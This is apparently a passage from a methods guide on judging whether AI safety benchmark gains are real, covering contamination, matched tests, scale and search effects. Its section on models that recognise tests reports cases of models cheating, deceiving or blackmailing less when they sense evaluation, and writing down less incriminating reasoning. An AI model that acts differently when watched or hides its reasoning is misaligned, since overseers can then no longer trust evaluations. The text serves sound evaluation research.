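The most direct check is to search the training data for long sequences of words that also appear in the test. Few developers release that data, so outsiders often search the web instead. A match doesn't prove that the model benefited, since the page may contain the question without the answer, and short questions can match unrelated text. Finding no match proves even less, because filters can miss imitations of test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters that developers had described for models including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on imitations they had already confirmed, and no filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

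Developers could report their own searches for leaked questions, but few do so in detail. Angulo and colleagues had two people code 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and only 5% of these documents fully addressed whether test questions were in the training data.

Anyone who can query a model can check for leaked questions by rewording them. If the model has memorized the original wording, its accuracy should drop. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU and found that accuracy fell for most of the six models tested as the wording moved away from the original. The largest drops, of 20 points, were in law and ethics. However, accuracy can also drop because an indirect question is harder to understand, and a model trained on paraphrases may show no drop at all.

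A related method tests whether the model can recognize or complete the original text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), for instance, gives a model the first 60% of a question and checks whether it can produce the rest. These probes need a control, because a model can beat chance without having memorized the text. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna four versions of a text and asked which one appeared word for word in a public dataset. The original was the model's most likely choice for 47.2% of the texts, when guessing would give about 25%. The figure was also 47.2% for texts that had never been published, so the model apparently just preferred unaltered text.

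The third check compares the model's scores on questions written before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-6 Astra. The company was concerned that the model had seen the old software flaws in existing hacking tests, so it built a new test from flaws found between June and August 2026.

This check depends on knowing the model's training cutoff, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for that date. Asking the model is unreliable, as Claude Sonnet 5's changing answers showed. New factual questions have to be about old facts, because accuracy would drop on events from after the model's training even if no questions had leaked. The investigator also has to turn off web search or read the logs, since a model with search can find published answers during the test, however recent the questions are.

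### Building a matched test

The most convincing check is to write a new test that is as hard as the public one and see whether models do worse on it. The best-known example is GSM1k (2024), a re-creation of a popular school mathematics test. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions.

For truthfulness, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote the new questions without help from language models, using randomly chosen originals as a guide. They then tried four ways of telling the two sets apart:

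- Three models trained before TruthfulQA came out took both tests. Their scores differed by 1 to 3 points, within the margin of error.
- A classifier trained to separate old questions from new ones was right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.
- A statistical comparison of the questions' meanings found no significant difference.

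Of twenty newer models then given both tests, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. An earlier study had measured how often the same three models could fill in missing text from TruthfulQA exactly, and their order was reversed, with GPT-3.5 at 10%, GPT-4 at 12% and Mistral 7B at 15%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to use a memorization probe like this one to estimate how inflated a score is.

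The difficulty check was less precise than the others. The margin of error was 7 to 8 points for two of the three older models, so their results alone could not rule out a moderate difference in difficulty. The margin for the third was under 3 points. Haimes and colleagues also had to leave out the adversarial questions, which TruthfulQA's creators had selected because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong. Nobody could repeat that selection because that version is no longer available. Parts of the new test went online in January 2024, so it is only reliable for models whose training data ends before then, which excludes every current model.

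### What a 12-point gap means

Suppose that an older model scores 40% on a public test and its successor scores 70%. On a newly written test, they score 40% and 58%. The simplest estimate of how much exposure to the public test inflated the improvement is:

inflation = gain on the public test − gain on the matched new test = 30 − 18 = 12 points

A new test can produce this gap if its spread of difficulty differs from the public test's. Suppose that only 60% of its questions are like those in the public test, and that the rest are either so easy that both models get them right or so hard that neither does. The gain would then shrink from 30 points to 18. A new test that is harder by the same amount for both models would not produce the gap. If it took 12 points off each score, the models would get 28% and 58%, and the gain would still be 30 points.

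| Questions in the new test | Share of test | Older model's points | Newer model's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 16% | 16 | 16 |
| Like the public test | 60% | 24 | 42 |
| Very hard | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 40 | 58 |

These are the same scores as in the example, but here no questions leaked. The older model scored 40% on both tests, which doesn't rule this out because it shows only that the tests are equally hard for a model of its ability.

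A model as capable as the successor, with no exposure to the public test, would settle whether the 12 points are inflation, but one is rarely available because models from before a test's release tend to be weaker. Without one, the investigator can check whether the tests match in the share of questions that nearly every model gets right and the share that almost none does. If they match, the investigator can reasonably read the 12 points as inflation. A stronger check is possible if the test's creators set aside a random portion of the questions at the start, because any difference in scores between the public and reserved portions then comes from exposure or chance.

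If each test has 100 questions and the four scores are independent, the margin of error on the 12-point gap is about 19 points, so the gap could be due to chance and there may be no inflation. With 500 questions in each, the margin is between 8 and 9 points, which is smaller than the gap.

Some of the remaining 18 points may still not reflect better behavior outside the test. A matched test has the same style as the original, so a model trained on imitations of the original's questions will do well on both. The 10-to-11-point gains in the MuSR experiment were on questions that nobody had leaked or imitated. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second test of the same ability, one on which models score well above chance. For an improvement on SimpleQA, that could be a test of false claims in long answers.

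### Choosing which results to publish

Selective publication can create a trend of improving scores even if the models themselves aren't improving. If a new model is no better than the old one on 20 tests, it will still score higher on about ten of them by chance, and a developer could publish only those. Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model has a similar effect. If a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 3 points better than it really is, on average.

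Developers often have good reasons to drop a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company stopped using two tests of prompt injection because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. In 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. According to the system card, as quoted by Willison (2025), the model often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations. Both decisions are defensible, but they leave outsiders without a continuous series of results to compare across models. An investigator should list every test in a developer's previous system card and find out what happened to each one.

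How a test's questions are selected can also affect the comparison between models. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra used prompts from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' lower scores are therefore expected. Part of Astra's lead over them comes from how OpenAI made the test.

To check whether Astra had only learned to resist the attacks in its training, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This guards well against imitation, but it doesn't remove the bias against older models. In a second, more informative test, attackers that were also absent from training adjusted their strategy to each model they faced, and Astra still did better than its predecessors.

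### Models that recognize a test

Developers' reports show that models often recognize safety tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did so at a significant rate and did not always mention it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests, these readings linked a concrete choice the model made to its belief that it was being tested. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

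That does not mean 43% of the results are wrong. The choice could be minor, or could make the model look worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the system card and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changed the model's behavior.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The newer model therefore appears to improve on the older one by 23 points without the sentence and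 by 46 points with it, so half of the larger improvement would depend on telling the model about the test. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task, so that ratio can't be assumed to hold for other tests.

Correlations are harder to interpret. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, the model showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples, and it deceived less where it showed more awareness. But in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo attributes this to differences between the test environments, some of which produced both more awareness and less deception. Apollo found no consistent relationship within any one environment, so it no longer considers the correlation clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better because it recognized the tests.

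Experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested are more convincing. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that this awareness made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on the safety test FORTRESS. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, so some of the measured benefit of training against scheming may come from the model recognizing the test. The review nevertheless calls the evidence mixed.

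In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested. Developers train on web text, which contains more and more discussion of safety tests, so many models could improve on those tests at the same time without any developer adopting a new safety technique. How much of the actual trend this explains is unknown.

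The evidence is thinner still for hallucination. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination and sycophancy, and that it mentioned being tested significantly more often. The two changes could easily be unrelated. A trivia question in a test looks much like one from a user, so recognizing the test should matter less than it does in an elaborate story about blackmail.

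The best way to measure the effect is to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested and then rerun the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing it can disturb other behavior too, so researchers should also run the test while suppressing something unrelated, for comparison. Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested is easier but less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A fall in remarks about being tested may therefore only mean that the newer model writes down less of what affects its choices.

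## Separating safety techniques from scale and general capability

A genuine improvement, one not caused by leaked test questions, can still owe little to safety techniques. The main rival explanation is scale, meaning the computation, data and parameters that go into training a model. Developers tend to give each new model both more computation and more safety training than the last, so either scale or safety training could explain falling hallucination rates.

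Scale could plausibly reduce hallucination without any safety work, because a larger model retains more facts from its training data and so has fewer questions to guess at. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, it compared open-weight models (which anyone can download) of different sizes. Models with more parameters answered clearly more questions correctly, but they did not have consistently lower hallucination rates. One reason is that the company calculates this rate only over the questions a model fails to get right, so learning more facts doesn't automatically lower it. If the rate were instead the share of all questions answered wrongly, the same gain in knowledge would usually lower it.

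General capability is how well a model does across many tests of knowledge and reasoning. It is related to scale, but a developer can also raise it with better data or training methods, without making the model larger.

### Safety tests that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. They use "safetywashing" for presenting a capability improvement as a safety advance, for example by training a larger model and advertising its higher score on a test of truthfulness. Their method has five steps:

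1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and common sense. Put them in a table B with one row per model and one column per test.
2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the 12 weights, with squares that add up to 1, that spread the models out as widely as possible when applied to the columns. Statisticians call this set of weights the first principal component, or PC₁.
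4. Give each model *i* the weighted sum of its own scores:

capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

5. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety test, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

This one score captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results, because models that did well on one capability test tended to do well on the others. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues also correlated safety test results directly with training computation for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

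The paper reports correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%, and the paper treats anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench (answers people would prefer) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
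| Resistance to automatically optimized jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |

More capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, so a developer could have raised either score by training a larger model. But more capable models were more sycophantic and no better at resisting jailbreaks.

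For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended on the metric. One common metric, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU. Another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = squared calibration error + average of a(1 − a)

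Here *a* is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the second model's Brier score is 0.15 lower just because it is right more often. Someone who tracked calibration with this metric could therefore attribute an improvement to a technique for expressing uncertainty when the model had only become more accurate.

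The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability was still 69.7% among base models, which have had no post-training, so it does not come only from safety training. However, scores rose more steeply with capability among chat models, so post-training may have helped capable models more. Post-training also worsened calibration, with calibration error 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

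All of these results are for models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Falcon, and the sample was small, at 26 models. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 90% for the MT-Bench correlation of 78.7%, and about −63% to 9% for the human-written jailbreak correlation of −31.4%. These intervals treat the models as independent, but several came from the same family, so the true uncertainty is larger. The MT-Bench result is fairly secure, but two of the three jailbreak correlations are hard to distinguish from zero.

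*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, measures a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. The researchers first gave each model a reason to say something false, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to establish its belief. They counted a lie when the first statement contradicted the neutral answers. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. They conclude that design decisions and fine-tuning probably explain why some models were more honest. The negative correlation is good evidence that scale didn't make these models honest, but it doesn't identify which design decision mattered.

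### Correlations that disappear with more models

Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The tests concern agents, models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes.

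Across 18 models, the ability to recognize harmless records on R-Judge was almost uncorrelated with performance on AgentHarm (+0.02). The first seven models had shown a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The result for all 18 is also unstable, since leaving out a single developer's models could move it to −0.22 or +0.39.

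The link between safety and capability was no steadier. The correlation between MMLU scores and recognition of harmless records in R-Judge was 0.85 across nine models but 0.16 across 20. The correlation also depended on the scoring method, as it did for calibration. R-Judge's official score, which gives no direct credit for recognizing harmless records, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU across the same 20 models.

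AgentHarm has a different problem, because a model that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models in the comparison, had the best AgentHarm score. A more capable successor could score worse only because it completes more of the harmful tasks it attempts. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each model two tools that would complete the same task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool, but the safe one keeps returning errors. Since using the harmful tool takes no special skill, the test measures willingness instead of ability. In these tests, a model's general capability was largely unrelated to how often it chose the harmful tool.

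### Developers still differ after adjustment

Wang and colleagues went on to ask whether models with similar capability also have similar safety. They extended the comparison to 41 models from 12 developers. Their measure of capability was a knowledge score that combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used two measures of safety:

- how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios
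- how safely it responded to 50 forbidden requests under three published jailbreaks

They adjusted each model's safety rank for its knowledge score and compared the seven developers with at least three models. They measured the differences between developers on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that developer explains all the remaining variation. The effect size was 0.34 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.57 for jailbreaks. When they left out one developer at a time, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for blackmail and leaking and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks. Three models had nearly the same knowledge score, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

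The relationship between knowledge and safety also differed between developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's more knowledgeable models were safer than their less knowledgeable ones on both measures, while Google's, Meta's and Mistral's were less safe on both. If capability by itself made models safer, the more knowledgeable models should have been safer at every developer.

That is reasonable evidence that something other than knowledge affects safety, but Wang and colleagues say that none of it is causal. The knowledge score leaves out skills such as planning and using tools. They ran each model only once on most tests, and their comparisons within developers used only four to eight models each. "Developer" covers everything a company does differently, from its choice of data to its safety training, so the result can't show which technique made the difference.

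Their jailbreak results differ from those of 2024. Across the 41 models, those with more knowledge tended to resist jailbreaks somewhat better (correlation 0.34, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). The two studies used different tests and models, so this doesn't establish a trend. A change would make sense, though, if developers had begun to put their strongest protections on their most capable models. Capability would then be a marker for the protections, not the cause of the resistance.

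In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute compared models' robustness in an attack competition with their GPQA scores. More capable models were slightly more robust, but the differences were much smaller than the 40-fold gap, which Davies attributed to targeted investment by companies. That investment included both extra training and separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, so even if Davies is right, the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed.

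### When adjusting for capability removes too much

Adjusting for capability in effect means comparing models with the same capability score. This works when capability is only a confounder, for example because the developer gives its newest safety training to its most capable models.

But a safety technique can also make a model more capable, and capability then mediates part of the technique's effect on safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the general test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Adjusting for the larger models' scores would remove part of the technique's effect.

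An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose a model's rate of false answers is 60% minus half a percentage point for every point of its capability score. A new training method lowers the rate by a further 8 percentage points directly and also raises the capability score by 10. Making the model larger raises the capability score by 20.

| Model | Capability score | False answers |
|---|---|---|
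| Small, without the method | 40 | 40% |
| Small, with the method | 50 | 27% |
| Large, without the method | 60 | 30% |
| Large, with the method | 70 | 17% |

When the developer replaces the first model with the last, false answers fall by 23 points. Comparing models of the same size shows that the method accounts for 13 of those points and the larger size for the other 10.

An investigator who adjusts for capability would instead compare the last model with one that scores 70 without the method. That model would have to be even larger, and it would give false answers to 25% of questions. The investigator would then credit the method with only 8 points of the reduction in errors, although the method also caused the other 5 by making the model more capable.

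Adjustment can also overstate a method's benefit. If the method lowered the capability score by 10 points instead of raising it, the adjusted estimate would still be 8 points, but the real benefit would be only 3.

In the original example, the rate of false answers would be 13 points higher without the method. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, focuses more on whether a technique improves safety beyond what greater capability would bring anyway, and by that measure the improvement is 8 points. Both measures are legitimate, and people who disagree about whether a technique "really" improved safety may be disagreeing about which one to use.

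To estimate a technique's effect, an investigator should adjust for things the technique could not have changed. For a post-training technique, these include the model's size, its pretraining computation, and the pretrained checkpoint's capability. Outsiders rarely have any of this information for commercial models, so they often adjust for the finished model's test scores, which the technique may have changed. Techniques that alter the pretraining data are even harder to evaluate because there is no earlier checkpoint to score. The developer would have to pretrain a second model without the change.

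Safety can also correlate strongly with capability when a technique works well, because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a widely adopted technique can itself make safety correlate with scale. For example, a form of jailbreak training might help small models a little and large ones a lot. Once every developer used it, resistance to jailbreaks would rise with capability, and an investigator looking only at the correlation might conclude that scale had solved the problem and the training had done nothing.

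### One recipe at several sizes

The clearest way to separate size from technique is to apply the same training to models of different sizes and measure each one before and after. Canale did this with seven Qwen2.5 models, which have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Every run started from the released pretrained model and trained a small add-on to correct one kind of failure, until the model met a fixed target:

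- **Truthfulness:** false answers to at most 10% of TruthfulQA questions.
- **Stated dispositions:** risky answers to at most 5% of questions about matters such as seeking power or resisting correction.
- **Sycophancy:** answers that match the user's stated view on at most 55% of questions, where 50% would be the level expected by chance.

The model also had to stay within 2 points of its original MMLU accuracy, so that a correction that damaged the model didn't count. Canale then estimated how the computation needed for the correction, B, grows with the number of parameters, N:

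B(N) = a · N^α

The computation needed to train on each example is proportional to the model's size. An α of 1 therefore means that large and small models need the same number of examples, and an α below 1 means that larger models need fewer.

| Failure | α | 95% interval | Computation needed by a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.9 times as much |
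| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 3 times as much |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | 7 times as much |

The sycophancy estimate was 0.89 in Canale's preregistered analysis. It fell to 0.83 after two more runs on the largest model, whose first run had been erratic. Canale treats sycophancy as undecided because the interval, when widened to allow for the number of analyses, extends from 0.52 to 1.15.

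When α is below 1, a developer that spends a fixed share of its computation on safety training gets a greater safety improvement with a larger model. Some of that improvement requires both the added size and the training.

The failure rates before correction are just as useful for attribution. From the smallest model to the largest, false answers fell from 53% to 12% without corrective training, while agreement with the user's view rose from 61% to 96%. Risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%. If a developer had moved from the uncorrected smallest model to the corrected largest one, false answers would have fallen by about 43 points, 41 of them from the change of model alone. The same change would have raised sycophancy by 35 points, and corrective training would have had to reverse that increase before producing any net improvement. In this model family, scale is therefore a plausible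 alternative explanation for a drop in false answers, but a very poor one for a drop in sycophancy.

The 41 points are not a general estimate of what scale contributes. Training stopped soon after a model met the target, so more training might have reduced false answers further. Correcting the smaller model first would also leave less of the improvement to attribute to size, a problem that arises whenever several causes contribute to the same result. The seven models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings, not just size.

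One weakness of the exponents is that they can depend on the chosen target. Larger models started closer to the original target of 10% false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, α for truthfulness rose from 0.09 (the original target, measured in a comparable way) to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00. The advantage of larger models therefore came largely from their better starting point. The same check hardly changed the estimate for dispositions.

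In a replication on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, both exponents were again below 1. This time the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model; without it, α was 0.85, with an interval extending to 1.20. All the tests used questions with two possible answers, so some of the training may have taught the models the answer format. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced current models.

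Canale also reanalyzed public data on small Pythia models that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computation needed to bring the attacks' success rate down to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). These models classified text instead of chatting, and the largest had 2.6 billion parameters. Smaller models also received more rounds of training, so the recipe wasn't quite the same at every size.

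### How other size comparisons mix in the recipe

Most published comparisons between large and small models are less controlled. For instance, *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests how much models know about particular people, places and things. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognize the subject of the question in 54.75% of responses, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models. The commercial models also differed in training data and post-training, so size may explain anything from a little to nearly all of that 43-point difference.

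*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests models on coding requests that no model can fulfill. Some are impossible in theory, and others rely on software packages that don't exist but have plausible names. On the theoretical requests, the hallucination rate fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models give the cleanest comparison because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The larger one hallucinated on 26% of the theoretical requests and the smaller one on 30%. On the invented packages, the rate was 80% for the larger model and 79% for the smaller. Both models had an overall rate of 46%.

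Greater size therefore made little difference when the recipe was held constant. The two gpt-oss models are closer in size than the smallest and largest groups, which could explain some of the contrast. But the result for invented packages is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale alone will remove this kind of hallucination. It is also the more dangerous kind, since an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent.

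An overall score can hide effects of size that cancel out. *To See or To Please* (2026) compares two Qwen2.5 models that answer questions about images, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. Their accuracy was similar, at 72.1% and 73.5%. The larger model much less often ignored the image and relied on the wording of the question (4.7% against 27.5%), but it more often showed what the researchers call visual sycophancy, giving an answer that fits the question instead of what the image shows (40.1% against 25.5%).

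The same researchers compared models from two generations at nearly the same size, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points. They also report that a change in post-training can restore a model's tendency to refuse when it should. Comparing generations at one size rules out size as an explanation, but a new generation usually has new pretraining data too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a safety technique from the effects of the developer's other changes.

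Isolating the technique requires an ablation that starts from one pretrained checkpoint. Running it at two or more model sizes fills in all four rows of the table in the invented example and shows whether the technique works equally well on small and large models. It may not, since human feedback lowered the general scores of small models and raised those of large ones. Such an experiment can take little computing on open-weight models. Canale's main set of 67 runs took 68 hours of computing on graphics processors. Safety training for a leading commercial model takes far more, and only its developer has the pretrained checkpoint.

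## Separating the model from search, reasoning time and product safeguards

The model is only one part of a product such as ChatGPT. The developer also writes instructions that precede the user's first message, connects the model to a search engine, sets how long it can reason before answering, and often runs separate filters over the conversation. Changing any of these can reduce false or harmful answers without changing the model. An investigator therefore has to know whether the old and new results came from the same setup before crediting a training technique.

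### How search removes errors and adds others

A model with search writes a query, receives a list of links with short extracts, opens some of the pages and answers with their text in its context. This helps most with rare facts, which models can't learn reliably in pretraining. The user can also follow the citations and check the answer.

But the search engine may return a poor or outdated page, the model may misread a good one, or the model may cite a real source for something the source doesn't support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the test SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim cited the real SimpleQA paper, but SimpleQA's creators wanted answers that do not change over time.

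OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a task that would normally need search, but the search tool wasn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention this in its final message about ten times as often as Astra did. A test that didn't include a search tool would miss this improvement.

Search can also hide differences between models on easy questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o Search Preview reached 90% accuracy on SimpleQA and that GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1%. About 3% of the test's questions are thought to contain errors, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

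### HalluHard with and without search

HalluHard is a harder test with 950 starting questions, including 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, an automated judge checks the replies in four steps:

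1. It splits each reply into single claims with their citations.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim, up to five times.
3. It opens the most relevant sources in full, including PDFs, and selects the passages that bear on the claim.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists and whether the work supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues limited the cost by using 100 starting questions in each of these domains and checking up to five claims per reply. For coding, the judge reads the whole reply and counts it as a hallucination if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

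They compared the judge with two people on about 120 claims from the research domain. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97% of decisions about whether the reference was right and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively.

These rates measure how often citations fail to support the model's claims, not how often the claims are false. A true claim therefore counts as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it. The test can also miss some of the errors that search adds, because a false claim can pass if the model accurately repeats a bad source.

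Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without search.

| Domain | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

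Search lowered the average hallucination rate by about 16 points for GPT-5.2-thinking and 30 for Opus 4.5, though the effect varied widely by domain. With search, the rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on coding, but those increases are small enough to be chance. Even if every claim and reply were independent, the margins of error would be about 3 points for the legal result and 5 for the coding one. Both models still hallucinated often with search.

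In the research domain, search reduced the share of claims with invented or wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell much less for GPT-5.2-thinking (73.8% to 51.6%) than for Opus 4.5 (83.9% to 29.5%). Fan and colleagues think this is because GPT cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Some of Opus 4.5's larger gain may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read.

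Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later turns. Hallucination rose over the conversation in tasks that required citations, but tended to fall in coding because the follow-up questions were narrower.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5 show a much smaller effect in percentage points. On FActScore, a test that breaks a long answer into single facts and checks each one, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing off and 1.0% with it on. That drop of 2.7 points removed 73% of the errors, compared with 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking on HalluHard. The effect of search depends so much on the questions and the model that an investigator cannot subtract a standard amount from a trend.

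### Reasoning time

Developers usually offer several reasoning settings for one model. Fan and colleagues tried them on HalluHard's legal questions.

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but further increases had no consistent effect, and they made almost no difference to Opus 4.5. One possible reason is that longer reasoning led to more detailed answers, which left more room for mistakes. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning off and 920 on the high setting.

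The main HalluHard results for GPT-5.2-thinking use medium reasoning effort. If OpenAI had changed the default from medium to high, the hallucination rate on legal questions would have fallen by almost 8 points with no change to the model. A chart that labels each result only with the model's name would make this look like an improvement in training.

The size of an improvement between models can also depend on the reasoning setting. OpenAI tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, and the difference was especially large at very low reasoning settings. Choosing conversations in which earlier models failed also favors the new model, as it did in OpenAI's jailbreak test. An investigator should compare the models at several settings and record how much text or time each one used, since "medium"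 may not mean the same amount of reasoning for both.

### Testing both models both ways

To separate the effect of a new model from the effect of search, an investigator needs four results: the old and new models, each with and without search. They should use the same questions and the same search tool. Suppose the error rates are as follows:

| | Without search | With search | Reduction from search |
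|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| New model | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
| Reduction from the new model | 15 points | 5 points | |

If the old product had no search and the new one does, errors fall by 25 points, from 40% to 15%. Changing only the model would have lowered them by 15 points, and adding only search would have lowered them by 20. Those two reductions add up to 35 points, more than the total, because some of the errors that search prevents are ones the new model no longer makes. The size of this overlap is the interaction:

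interaction = (reduction from search in the old model) − (reduction from search in the new model) = 20 − 10 = 10 points

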